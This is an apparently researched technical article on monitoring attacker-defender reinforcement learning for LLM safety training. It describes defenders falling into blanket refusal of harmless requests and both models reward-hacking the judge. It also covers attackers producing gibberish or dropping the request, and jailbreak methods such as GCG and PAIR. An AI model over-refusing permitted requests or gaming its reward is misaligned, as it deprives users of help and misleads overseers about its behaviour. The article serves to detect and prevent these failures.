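# Monitoring attacker-defender training of language models for degenerate outcomes

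## How attacker and defender are trained together, and how it goes wrong

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, mostly using fixed collections of harmful prompts written by people or produced by known jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). A model trained this way remains vulnerable to rewordings that the collection doesn't cover. Attacker-defender training replaces the fixed collection with a second language model. This model, the attacker, learns to rewrite requests so that the original model, the defender, answers them wrongly. The defender learns to refuse or safely handle harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. An automatic judge, either a classifier or another language model, labels every exchange, and the labels become the reward for both models. Both learn by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earned a high reward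 more likely and outputs that earned a low one less likely.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of training one language model to attack another back to work from 2022. The early systems kept the defender fixed. In co-training, both models update in the same run, and each faces the current version of the other. The main co-training systems date from 2025 and 2026.

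Training the attacker and defender together is attractive because it provides a steady supply of new attacks aimed at whatever the defender still gets wrong. But nearly all of the reward comes from the judge's labels, and there are easy ways to earn it. For example, a defender can earn it by refusing everything, because it then never produces anything harmful. A degenerate outcome is a state like this, in which the rewards look good or stable but the attacks or the defender are useless.

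### One training step

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, whose reward is simple enough to write out in full.

Each training step starts with plain requests, called seeds. Liu and colleagues draw them from 26,000 prompts in WildJailbreak, a public dataset. Half of these prompts are harmful and half are harmless. A harmful seed might ask for a program that deletes government files, and a harmless one for a program that reads public government files. Half of each kind go to the defender unchanged, and the attacker rewrites the rest. It has to turn a harmful seed into a stealthier request with the same intent, and a harmless seed into one that looks suspicious but is still harmless. The harmless seeds are essential because a defender trained only on harmful prompts could refuse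 them all without penalty.

The attacker first writes private reasoning and then the rewritten prompt. Only the prompt reaches the defender, which also reasons privately before it answers. The judge, a classifier named WildGuard-7B, then gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

The defender's reward has two terms based on these labels, a harm term of size *h* and a refusal term of size *f*, where *h* and *f* are both positive.

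| Judge's label for the prompt | Defender's response | Harm term | Refusal term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | refusal | +h | +f | h + f |
| harmful | harmless, but no refusal | +h | −f | h − f |
| harmful | harmful | −h | −f | −h − f |
| harmless | harmless answer | +h | +f | h + f |
| harmless | refusal | +h | −f | h − f |
| harmless | harmful | −h | +f | −h + f |

The attacker receives the negative of this total, so it gains when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless prompt. Both players also get a bonus for following the required output format, or an equal penalty for breaking it. Only the attacker is scored on keeping the seed's intent. It gets a bonus if the judge puts the rewritten prompt in the same class as the seed (harmful or harmless), and a penalty if not.

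That intent term is coarse. If the attacker turns the request about deleting government files into a request for a disinformation campaign, the full bonus still applies because both requests are harmful. The attacker's instructions tell it to stay on topic, but no part of the reward checks this. The refusal term also depends on the judge's label for the *rewritten* prompt. When the attacker softens a harmful seed until the judge labels it harmless, the defender earns the full h + f for answering it. *MAGIC*, a later paper by Wen, He and colleagues (2026), ties the refusal term to the seed's class instead. This fixes that problem but punishes the defender for answering a prompt that may by then be harmless.

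### From reward to update

A raw reward does not tell the training algorithm whether an output was better or worse than usual. The algorithm therefore converts it into an advantage, a score relative to some baseline. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method of MAGIC and of Bullwinkel and colleagues' system AdvGRPO, the model writes a group of several outputs for the same input, and the advantage of output *i* is

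A(i) = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the attacker writes eight versions of one seed and only one succeeds, earning a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful attack gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. The update then makes the successful wording much more likely. A rare success therefore has a large effect on the update, which helps learning but is plausibly one reason the attacks can narrow so fast.

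If all eight outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues set it to zero explicitly, so that such groups contribute no gradient. If a defender has started to refuse a harmless prompt every time, all its sampled answers take the same penalty. The update therefore does nothing to correct the refusals, at least until one sample complies.

Self-RedTeam is less exposed to this problem. It samples one output per prompt and normalises over the whole batch, separately for each role, so refusing a harmless prompt still scores below refusing a harmful one, and training still discourages it.

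Training also uses a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far a trained model's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint. For each token, Liu and colleagues take the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's, add these up over the rest of the output, multiply by 0.01 and subtract the result from the reward. For an output of 100 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.5, the reward at the first token would fall by 0.5. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the penalty is meant to keep both models close to human-readable text, which is a small part of all the strings they could produce. A large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty.

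### One model or two, opposed rewards or not

Self-RedTeam uses a single set of weights for both roles and switches between them by instruction, which saves memory. MAGIC, AdvGRPO and AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues) train two separate models. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) freezes one base model and trains a small add-on module, a LoRA adapter, for each role.

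One argument against sharing weights between the attacker and defender is that the two roles require conflicting updates. When the defender resists an attack, the update makes the safe answer more likely and the attack prompt less likely. When the attack succeeds, the update makes the prompt more likely and the unsafe answer less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model gets stuck between the two objectives, and that weaker attacks are one result. Paulus and colleagues also object that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is therefore unsafe as a defender.

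Designs also differ in whether the rewards are zero-sum, meaning that one player gains what the other loses. The harm and refusal terms are zero-sum in both Self-RedTeam and MAGIC. Paulus and colleagues think this makes the attacker's job too easy, because an attack that reduces the defender to gibberish counts as a win. Gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good way to handle a harmful request. The rewards in the table above partly support this argument. If a harmful prompt produces gibberish and the judge labels it harmless and not a refusal, the defender gets h − f instead of the h + f it would have earned by refusing. The attacker gains 2f without eliciting anything dangerous. A separate problem is that the same gibberish would earn the defender the full reward on a harmless prompt.

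AdvGame addresses this by swapping the goals instead of negating them. The attacker earns reward when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects (redirects to safe, related information) on a harmless one. Gibberish achieves neither, so it no longer earns reward.

### The degenerate outcomes

Six kinds of failure recur, and a run can show several of them together.

- Unreadable attacks: the attacker produces strings with no meaning for a human reader. La Malfa and colleagues report that some of their adapter runs became unstable and derailed into nonsense, typically a long row of exclamation marks. The same thing can happen to a defender's answers.
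- Attacks that drop the request: the rewritten prompt is fluent and no longer asks for what the seed asked for. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender, its attack success stayed high while the share of rewrites that kept the seed's class fell markedly.
- A few attacks repeated: the attacker applies one or two templates to every seed. Bullwinkel and colleagues found this tendency in their GRPO runs, and Liu and colleagues in their attacker-only ones.
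- An attacker that stops attacking. Most starting models have had safety training of their own, and Wen and colleagues found that an ordinary Llama model often refused to rewrite harmful requests at all, so they first fine-tuned it on examples of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe reasoning models that recognise the task as adversarial and censor themselves. In multi-turn training they also met attackers that answered the harmful request themselves and never wrote a prompt for the defender.
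- Blanket refusal, or answers that are safe and useless. The second form is harder to catch, because an evasive or empty answer to a harmless question need not count as a refusal.
- Players that exploit the judge: either model finds outputs that the judge scores wrongly. AdvGRPO has a guard against one such trick, switching languages. The defender's reward drops to zero if more than 30% of the letters in its answer are non-Latin and the request was in English.

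### What the equilibrium argument does and does not establish

The theory behind Self-RedTeam uses the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can raise its own reward by changing only its own strategy. Liu and colleagues analyse an idealised game in which the defender scores −1 for an unsafe response and from 0 to 1 for a safe one. A plain refusal scores exactly 0 because it is safe but of low quality. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium of this game, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt.

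The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt. The defender would get −1 against an attacker that always sent this prompt. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well as that attacker, so the defender must get −1 against it too. But the defender could get zero by refusing everything, so the pair was not an equilibrium.

The always-refusing defender is what makes the proof work. La Malfa and colleagues noticed that it can also be the equilibrium.

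A game with two prompts shows how this training can go wrong. Refusing the harmful prompt scores 0 and answering it scores −1, while refusing the harmless prompt scores 0 and answering it helpfully scores +1. If the attacker always sends the harmful prompt, a defender that refuses everything gets 0 and cannot do better, because answering would score −1. The attacker cannot do better either, because this defender scores 0 on both prompts, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The ideal defender, which refuses the harmful prompt and helps with the harmless one, also gets 0 against this attacker. This is a Nash equilibrium too, because switching to the harmless prompt would only give the defender a point. The expected reward is 0 in both equilibria, and the defenders differ only in how they respond to the harmless prompt, which the attacker never sends.

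In the general version too, refusing everything is a best response only if the attacker keeps to prompts where no answer earns a positive reward. To justify this condition, La Malfa and colleagues keep the attacker close to a reference attacker that already meets it, and prove that a small shift in the mix of prompts can raise the defender's best achievable reward only slightly. This shows only that refusing everything is nearly optimal. For an exact equilibrium, they also require that the defender still has nothing to gain by answering the shifted attacker.

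So the theorem covers safety and leaves usefulness open. How much does this matter in practice? Less than it first appears, because the reward in actual use differs from the idealised one. Self-RedTeam's defender loses 2f whenever it refuses a prompt that the judge considers harmless, and a quarter of its prompts are harmless seeds that the attacker never touches. The attacker has no means of keeping harmless prompts away from the defender, and a defender that refuses everything could always do better by answering them. Liu and colleagues make the point formally by treating "must not refuse benign queries" as a constraint on which defenders the game allows. (Their proof then needs a new fallback, since the constraint excludes the always-refusing defender. One that refuses harmful prompts and safely answers harmless ones would serve, provided the model can tell them apart.)

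Other approaches also rule out the bad equilibrium in theory. Wen and colleagues use a stricter concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This eliminates the refuser in the two-prompt game. Paulus and colleagues show that their game, with the KL penalty included, has exactly one equilibrium if each model is idealised as a table with a separate, freely adjustable entry for every input. Neither result guarantees that gradient updates on a real network will reach the desired equilibrium, and both assume that the judge's reward is correct.

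In practice, penalizing a model for refusing harmless prompts does not always prevent over-refusal. In one of Liu and colleagues' ablations, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained without the private reasoning complied with only 53% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, down from 98% before training, even though its reward included this penalty throughout.

### Why the reward curve is not enough

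The defender's average reward can rise to its maximum, h + f, and stay there for several reasons. The defender may be excellent. The attacker may have stopped attacking and be sending polite apologies, which the judge labels harmless and the defender answers politely. The attacker may also be sending milder requests, or the defender may be using a style of answer that the judge always passes.

A plateau at a lower reward is no easier to interpret. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that refuses everything gets h + f on the harmful half and h − f on the harmless half, for an average of h. A defender that answers every harmless prompt well and responds to every harmful one with safe, related information instead of refusing gets h − f on the harmful half and h + f on the harmless half, so it also averages h. The first defender is useless, while the second is close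 to what AdvGame aims for. Plotting the reward separately for harmful and harmless prompts would distinguish these two defenders, but it would not reveal the apologising attacker.

In an ablation, Paulus and colleagues replaced a judge that compares two responses with one that scores each response alone. Both players' validation rewards looked better, but the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a standard set, against the resulting defender was 14.1%, up from 4.7%. They interpret this as reward hacking, or exploitation of the judge, and point out that the two reward curves came from different judges, so the apparent improvement was misleading.

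Most recorded failures look like states where training got stuck, and there is little evidence that all of them are bad equilibria. La Malfa and colleagues prove that an always-refusing equilibrium exists in the idealised game, but they do not show a training run settling into it. A model that prints exclamation marks loses even its format bonus, and almost any change would raise its reward, so it is not at an equilibrium. When all of a defender's sampled answers are refusals, a better strategy exists, but no gradient leads to it. An attacker that refuses to attack is usually still following its original safety training. The distinction matters in practice because a stuck run may recover from an earlier checkpoint with a different learning rate, group size or starting attacker, whereas a run at a true equilibrium of its reward would probably drift back until somebody changed the reward.

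## Setting up the measurements before the run starts

A team needs fixed points of comparison to tell why a reward curve moved, and it has to set up most of them before the first update. For example, once the attacker has trained on a seed request, the team can no longer use that request to test how the attacker handles new ones.

### What to prepare

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) co-trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a smaller defender to see whether the attacks would become more alike. The seed requests came from AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 harmful requests. Before training, Tava assigned 286 of them to training, 26 to checks during the run and 208 to a final test, and divided a pool of harmless prompts in the same way.

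After every attacker update, the current attacker writes eight new attacks for each of the 26 held-out requests, because stored attacks would only show what an earlier attacker could do. The requests, sampling temperature and random seeds stay the same between checks, so that only the attacker changes. A frozen copy of the starting defender answers the attacks, and the judge labels the answers.

The harmless prompts should include plain requests and borderline ones, which sound dangerous but are not, and the borderline ones should come from more than one source. Liu and colleagues' Llama model without private reasoning came to refuse nearly half of WildJailbreak's suspicious-looking harmless prompts. Yet its compliance rose from 92.4% to 98.5% on XSTest, a set of 250 hand-written prompts of a similar kind. LLM-LAT, a rival safety method, produced a model with the opposite pattern, which complied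 with 82% of the WildJailbreak prompts but 0.4% of the XSTest ones. With only one of these sets, they would have missed or understated one of the failures. Tava's checks used 56 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, which might not have revealed a problem confined to suspicious-sounding requests.

The independent judge has to be a different model from the one that gives the reward. Bullwinkel and colleagues train with scores from GPT-4.1 and evaluate attacks with a classifier from HarmBench. Tava used that classifier for both training and evaluation, so a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), could not determine why some patterns of attack kept succeeding more often than others, even against a defender that never changed. The reason could have been a bias in the judge, a weakness in the defender or the content of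 the attacks.

All of these measurements need a full reading at step zero, before any update. Tava's measure of attack diversity is a ratio to the starting attacker's diversity, so an error in the first reading carries over into every later one. The starting attacker wrote fewer than two usable attacks for one of the 26 requests, and that request dropped out of the comparison. Repeating the step-zero reading with several random seeds is worthwhile because it takes little compute and shows how much each measurement varies when the models have not changed.

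The team also has to decide early what to log. For the follow-up, Tava reanalysed the saved records of 110,592 attacks from the earlier runs without repeating any training. But those records did not include the probability that the attacker gave to a fixed set of attacks before and after each update, so Tava could not test directly whether training was making the successful attacks more likely.

### Keeping the probes out of training

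Tava stored a hash of every data split before training. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents do. The run does not start if a split's hash differs from the stored one.

This guards against someone editing or swapping a file, but not against near-duplicates. If a benchmark contains several wordings of one request, a random split will put some in training and others in the probe set, so the team should also search for pairs close in meaning. A second probe set from a different source also helps. Tava reserved 172 requests from HarmBench as one.

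The defender usually trains on more than the attacker's prompts, and the extra data need the same check. Liu and colleagues, for instance, add 30,000 ordinary question-and-answer examples, half of them built from harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Attack banks can also leak into training. If successful attacks from a check are added to the defender's training data, later readings on those requests will partly measure memorisation.

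Information can also leak, more subtly, through the people running the experiment. Each time they pick a checkpoint or adjust a setting after looking at the probe readings, those readings become a little too optimistic. A final test set that nobody opens during the run guards against this. Tava decided to end training after seeing favourable readings at update 22, partly for budget reasons, and warns that the reported intervals may be optimistic as a result. Its final test set remained unscored.

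### Live training data and fixed probes

Training already produces prompts, answers and labels, so a team can log them with almost no extra computation, while probe readings require more. The published systems use both kinds of measurement.

| System | Logged from live training | Measured on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | attacker's and defender's success, whether rewrites keep the seed's class, format errors | attack diversity |
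| Bullwinkel and colleagues | each reward as a separate curve | helpfulness on harmless prompts |
| Tava | attack success, invalid attacks, skipped updates, share of groups with a learning signal, KL divergence, gradient size | success against the frozen defender, attack diversity and length, refusals of harmless prompts |

The live data are plentiful, with 1,536 new attacks per attacker update in Tava's setup, compared with 208 in a probe bank. They also show the state of the learning process, which no probe does. In one run of the follow-up, Tava recorded an average KL divergence from the base model of 192 at the first update, 2,562 at the second, and below 3 for the next ten. A team that looked only at a probe reading after update 12 would have missed the early spike. The share of groups with a learning signal can also be measured only from live data. In the first study it rose from 39%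 to 89%. If it had fallen to zero, the attacker would have stopped learning, even if its probe scores looked steady.

The attacker influences what live data contain, so a falling refusal rate may only mean that the attacker is sending milder prompts. The refusal rate on the harmless seeds that Self-RedTeam's attacker never rewrites is easier to interpret, but the defender trains on those prompts, so they cannot replace a held-out set.

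The live attack success rate is even harder to interpret because both models it depends on are changing. If it falls from 40% to 20%, the defender may have learned to resist, or the attacker may have got worse. Sending the same attacks to a frozen copy of the starting defender helps to separate these explanations. If 40% still succeed against the frozen copy, the defender has improved. If only 20% do, the attacker has become less effective against the starting defender, and there is no sign yet that the defender has learned anything.

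In the follow-up, for example, Tava ran ordinary co-training alongside a version in which the defender never trained. Late in the co-trained run, between 57% and 65% of the live attacks beat the current defender, while 84% of the final probe attacks beat the starting defender. In the run with the untrained defender, the corresponding figures were 51–67% and 67%. The gap of about 20 points in the co-trained run plausibly reflects what the defender had learned. The evidence is thin, since there was only one run of each kind and the live and probe attacks used different seed requests.

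Scoring the attacker against a frozen defender has two limitations. An attacker that adapts to the current defender may drop tricks that only worked on the frozen one, so a lower score need not mean a weaker attacker. The score can also reach its maximum. By the end of every run in the follow-up, at least one of the eight attacks on each held-out request succeeded, so that measure could not rise any further. The share of all attacks that succeeded ranged from 53% to 84%, so it could still rise.

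Similarly, running a fixed bank of attacks from step zero against the current defender isolates changes in the defender. When the two models train in turns, measuring at each switch can also separate their changes. Bullwinkel and colleagues switch between attacker and defender every ten steps, so each measurement would capture changes in only one model since the previous measurement.

### How many prompts are enough

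Small probe sets give coarse measurements. With 56 harmless prompts, one extra refusal raises the refusal rate by 1.8 percentage points. Even if the defender answers all 56, its true refusal rate could still be about 5%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no refusals in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the usual upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%.

| Harmless prompts | One refusal moves the rate by | True rate still possible after zero refusals |
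|---|---|---|
| 56 | 1.8 points | 5.2% |
| 250 | 0.4 points | 1.2% |
| 585 | 0.2 points | 0.5% |

Tava allowed the refusal rate on harmless prompts to rise by at most five percentage points. With 56 prompts, the third additional refusal breaks that limit. If training made the defender refuse a further 5% of all harmless prompts, and it still refused every prompt it had refused before, there would be a roughly 46% chance that two or fewer of the 56 prompts were newly refused and the defender passed. If it refused a further 10%, it would pass about 7% of the time. A set of this size is therefore large enough to detect a collapse into blanket refusal, but it is poor at detecting a slow drift.

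How large should the set be to catch a drift? Say the refusal rate rises from 2% to 5%, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power) with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. For two separate samples, the standard approximation for the number of prompts in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% power. Putting in 0.02 and 0.05 gives 7.84 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585 prompts per reading. They have to be independent: 585 paraphrases of 50 questions carry much less information.

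Rerunning the same prompts at every check requires fewer prompts than drawing a new sample each time, because it removes the noise that arises when one sample happens to contain more prompts the model tends to refuse. Only the prompts whose outcome changed then matter. If training had no effect on the refusal rate, a changed prompt would be equally likely to go from answered to refused or from refused to answered, so six changes would all go in the same direction only one time in 32. If the refusal rate truly rose from 2% to 5%, with no changes in the opposite direction, 260 prompts would produce about eight new refusals on average, and at least six nearly 80% of the time. If 4% of prompts became refusals and 1% went the other way, the number of prompts needed would rise to about 430.

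If the chosen prompts miss the topics on which the defender is becoming too cautious, every reading will miss them. So it makes sense to rerun a fixed set of prompts and occasionally bring in a new one.

On the attack side, the number of seed requests matters more than the number of attacks. With 26 requests and one attack on each, the success rate moves in steps of 3.8 percentage points, and near 50% its margin of error is about 19 points either way. Writing eight attacks per request gives 208 attacks, but attacks on the same request are not independent, because some requests are easier than others. Tava accounts for this with a bootstrap, which repeatedly samples the requests at random with repeats allowed, keeps each request's eight attacks together, and recalculates the result. The spread of these results gives the confidence interval. A team running 208 attacks would usually learn more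 about average success from two attacks on each of 104 requests than from eight on each of 26, although measuring attack diversity requires several attacks per request.

### Setting the alarms

The thresholds should be in a dated file before the run starts, because a bad reading is easy to explain away afterwards. Tava fixed three conditions for stopping a run. The first was an invalid-attack rate above 20% in three attempts in a row, where invalid mostly means too short, too long or a refusal to attack. The second applied once the attacker had beaten the frozen defender within eight tries on at least half of the held-out requests. The run would stop if that share then stayed at or below 10% for four checks. The third was six updates in a row with too little signal to train on. No run met any of these conditions. They are meant to detect gross breakdowns, and Tava points out that an attacker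 can avoid triggering all three while its attacks grow increasingly alike.

All three conditions require a problem to persist, and readings from the same study show why. Tava set the diversity threshold at 0.75, the point at which the attacks on each request have lost a quarter of their starting diversity. In one run the estimate dropped to 0.66 at update 16 and returned to 0.83 two updates later. An alarm set to go off at the first crossing would have been responding partly to a fluctuation. For the main criterion, Tava required the whole 95% interval to lie below 0.75. At one check the estimate was 0.67 and the interval reached 0.754, so the run missed the criterion by 0.004, a margin too small to support much of a conclusion either way.

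Stricter rules take longer to trigger, however. In the three runs, the estimate first fell below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11. The first stretch of three consecutive checks with the whole interval below 0.75 began at updates 22, 22 and 20, near the end of the 24-update runs. A sensible compromise is to take a larger reading at the first crossing and stop the run only when the strict rule is met.

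A trend across several readings can give earlier warning than a single reading. In the co-trained run of the follow-up, Tava found that diversity at update 12 was 11% below its starting level, with an interval that just included no change. But a straight line fitted to the readings from updates 3 to 12 had a clearly negative slope, and by update 24 the run had lost 45% of its diversity. A flat early trend does not rule out a later decline. A run with half the learning rate showed no decline by update 12 but had lost 30% by update 24. Its final interval reached 0.78, so a rule based on the 0.75 threshold would have passed it. The chart should therefore show the measured values as well as the alarm.

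Alarm bands should be wider early in a run, when readings differ more between runs. Across Tava's three earlier runs, the standard deviation of the diversity ratio shrank from 0.30 to 0.03 as training went on. Bands also don't carry over from one training recipe to another. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained each of their variants with three random seeds. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the finished defender had a standard deviation of 5.4 points with the full recipe and 16.9 points when the attacker skipped its preliminary training. A band based on the first recipe would set off frequent alarms in the second.

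### Why many signals produce many false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to every signal at every check. Ten signals checked 100 times each give 1,000 chances for a false alarm, so a healthy run would produce about 50.

Requiring two breaches in a row greatly reduces false alarms if the readings are independent, because the chance of a double breach is then 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Each signal has 99 pairs of neighbouring checks, so ten signals would give about 2.5 false alarms.

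But the readings are seldom independent. Neighbouring checks use the same prompts and nearly the same models, so whatever caused the first false breach is likely to cause a second. If half of all false breaches repeat at the next check, ten signals give about 25 false alarms. Even a new attack bank may add little independent evidence. At the end of the first study, Tava drew a second bank from the same attackers, and between 47% and 74% of its texts also appeared in the previous one. A reading meant to confirm an alarm should therefore use new random seeds and, if possible, other held-out requests.

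The simpler remedy is to let only a few signals raise an alarm and keep the rest for diagnosis. Three signals, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would produce about three false alarms in 100 checks, or fewer if an alarm required a second breach. A lower false-alarm rate makes real problems harder to detect, which is another reason to use larger probe sets.

### How often to check

The interval between checks limits how quickly anyone can notice a problem. With a check every ten steps and a rule that requires two breaches in a row, a failure that begins just after a check may go unnoticed for 20 steps, even if it shows up clearly in both readings. Liu and colleagues train for 200 steps in roughly two to four hours on four H200 graphics processors, or about 36 to 72 seconds per step. At that rate, a 20-step delay would last 12 to 24 minutes, a tenth of the run.

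Behaviour can change completely in around ten steps, as it did when a reasoning attacker trained by Bullwinkel and colleagues went from censoring itself to attacking. Steps are not comparable between systems, though. One attacker update in Tava's setup can contain up to 64 optimizer steps, so checking after every update can leave that many steps between checks.

The extra computation is moderate if the large measurements are infrequent. Tava's probe bank of 208 attacks adds about 14% to the number of attacks the attacker writes for one update. Over a whole run, the 28 banks contained 5,824 attacks, compared with 36,864 used for training. Running 585 harmless prompts after every update would add 38% to the number of defender answers, while running them every eight updates would add less than 5%.

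A reasonable schedule is to log the live signals at every step, run a small fixed probe every five to ten steps (or after every update if updates are large), and take the full reading a few times per run and whenever an alarm goes off. The early part of the run deserves closer checking because the models can change fastest then. If the team saves both models at every check and a small probe later looks suspicious, they can take the full reading on the saved versions to find out when the trouble began.

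## Checking that attacks stay readable and keep the original request

A high attack success rate means little if the attacks are nonsense, or if they no longer ask for what their seeds asked for. The usual first check on readability is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a fixed language model. For an attack with tokens x₁ to x_T, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | c, x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

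where the sum runs over all T tokens, *p* is the probability that the scoring model gives to each token, and *c* is any text that the model reads first. A perplexity of 20 means that the model gave the tokens a probability of 1 in 20 on (geometric) average. Predictable text has a perplexity close to 1, and there is no upper limit.

### The choices behind the number

The scoring model has to stay the same for the whole run. Models with different vocabularies split text into different tokens, so their perplexities are not comparable. The attacker's starting checkpoint is a convenient scorer because training already keeps a copy for the KL penalty, but its scores largely reflect how far the attacker has moved from it. A general model from another family gives a better idea of whether the text reads like ordinary language.

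If the scorer is given the seed first, an attack that copies the seed scores as very predictable, and one that changes the subject scores as surprising, so it is simpler to leave the seed out of a readability check. The scorer should see only the prompt that reaches the defender, without the attacker's private reasoning or formatting tags.

Longer attacks also tend to have lower perplexity, because the first few tokens of a text, which are hard to predict with little before them, make up a smaller share of a longer text. Attack lengths can differ greatly between methods. When La Malfa and colleagues compared attackers built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the Self-RedTeam attacks averaged 59 tokens and those from their own separate-adapter method averaged 233.

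A team has to summarise many perplexities in a few numbers. Suppose 95 of 100 attacks have a perplexity of 20 and the other five are gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000. The median is 20, the mean is 269, and the exponential of the mean logarithm is 26. The gibberish has no effect on the median but accounts for almost all of the mean. A team does better to log the median, the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the share of attacks whose perplexity falls outside the range of the starting attacker's attacks.

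### High perplexity can mean gibberish or novelty

Liu and colleagues use perplexity as evidence that their attackers discovered new strategies. They measured it with the starting model, a Llama with its refusal behaviour removed. Perplexity was 8.62 for the starting model's own attacks, 20.00 for attacks after self-play, and 24.74 for attacks after self-play with added question-and-answer training. The average probability per token fell from about 12% to 4%. (The main text attributes the 8.62 to the attacker trained alone, but the detailed results attribute it to the starting model and list the other values as differences from it, so the detailed results are probably right.)

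How much of this is novelty? The comparison is tilted towards a rise, because the starting model was scoring its own text. If the scorer reads the same context as the attacker, then over whole outputs

average surprise to the starting model = attacker's entropy + KL divergence from the starting model

where surprise is −log p and entropy is how unpredictable the attacker's output is to the attacker itself. Before training, the KL divergence is zero. It can never be negative, so any change that leaves the entropy alone will raise the surprise. The change could be a new tactic, but it could equally be a new topic or worse grammar.

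A few gibberish attacks could also account for the whole rise in average perplexity from 8.62 to 24.74. Liu and colleagues do not say how they averaged. If they used plain means, about three gibberish attacks in every thousand, each with a perplexity of 5,000, would produce the increase with no change in the rest. If they averaged the logarithms, about 17% of the attacks would have to be gibberish of that kind.

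A separate classification also supports their view, since the self-play attacks used a wider range of tactics than those of the attacker trained alone. But the variant with the higher perplexity produced attacks that were slightly less diverse in meaning (0.863 against 0.866).

Several easy tests would strengthen the case that the rise in perplexity reflects novel attacks rather than gibberish. The median should rise along with the upper tail. Attacks should score far below copies of themselves with the words shuffled, which show how gibberish with the same vocabulary would score. If jailbreaks written by people also score around 25, that value is no sign of a problem. The attacks should also score as readable under a model from another family, and they should stay faithful to their seeds, because a change of topic can raise perplexity too.

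Unreadable attacks can still succeed. GCG, which uses the defender's gradients to search for effective strings of tokens, typically produces text that no person would write. Paulus and colleagues found that it succeeded on 61.6% of HarmBench's test requests against the original Qwen model and 25.3% against their trained defender. PAIR, which writes readable prompts, succeeded on only 7.2% against the trained defender. Paulus and colleagues deliberately train against natural-language attacks and leave the unreadable ones to perplexity-based filters. A team that makes the same choice should exclude unreadable successes from its attack success rate but save them, because they may still expose a weakness.

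### Low perplexity can hide a collapse

If the scoring model assigns each token a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, whether the text has 50 tokens or 500. Text with perplexity this low is usually repetitive or copied from something common in the model's training data.

An alarm for high perplexity could miss the collapse into exclamation marks that La Malfa and colleagues report, because the text is worthless but almost perfectly predictable after the first few marks. Suppose the scorer gives the first of 200 marks a probability of 1 in 10,000, the next nine 0.5 each and the remaining 190 0.99 each. The total surprise is 9.2 + 6.2 + 1.9, or about 17.4. Dividing by 200 tokens gives 0.087, which is a perplexity of 1.09.

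The KL penalty may not prevent this either. If the starting model is also the scorer and the trained attacker writes this row with probability 1, the log-ratios also add up to 17.4. With Liu and colleagues' coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is 0.17, about a third of the penalty an ordinary 100-token attack might get. These probabilities are only illustrative, but La Malfa and colleagues trained with a KL penalty and some of their runs still collapsed.

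Stock refusals also have low perplexity, because a reply like "I cannot help with that" is fluent, familiar text. An attacker that puts every seed into one elaborate template may show no unusual perplexity, because each attack is scored separately. The spread of scores may narrow, but measures that compare attacks with one another are much better at detecting the repetition.

Perplexity therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, and other signals to explain what happened when a reading crosses either.

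### Signals to read alongside perplexity

Attack length and repetition take the least compute to check. A model stuck repeating itself seldom writes the marker that ends its output, so many of its attacks reach the maximum length, which is 2,048 tokens in Self-RedTeam. The share of repeated tokens is one minus the number of distinct tokens divided by the total. For the row of 200 exclamation marks, it is 99.5%. Ordinary prose also repeats common words, and longer texts do so more, so this share should be compared with that of starting attacks of similar length. Some vocabularies combine several exclamation marks into one token, so a count of repeated characters is a useful backup.

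In a collapse like this, the share of outputs that break the required format should rise to nearly 100%. A high share doesn't prove that the attacks are useless, though. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, only 19% of the attacks from La Malfa and colleagues' method contained the private reasoning that the format requires, compared with 99% for Self-RedTeam. Yet their attacks succeeded on 24% of 100 requests against the same untrained model, compared with 9% for Self-RedTeam. Their smaller attacker sometimes left phrases such as "original prompt" or "revised prompt" in the attack. A perplexity check would probably miss these phrases, but a simple text search would find them.

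KL divergence from the starting model is worth logging both per token and per output, since the exclamation marks score 0.087 per token but 17.4 per output. Sudden jumps are more informative than the level, but they are a reason to look at samples, not to stop training immediately. In the run where Tava recorded a jump to 2,562, the KL was back below 3 at the next update.

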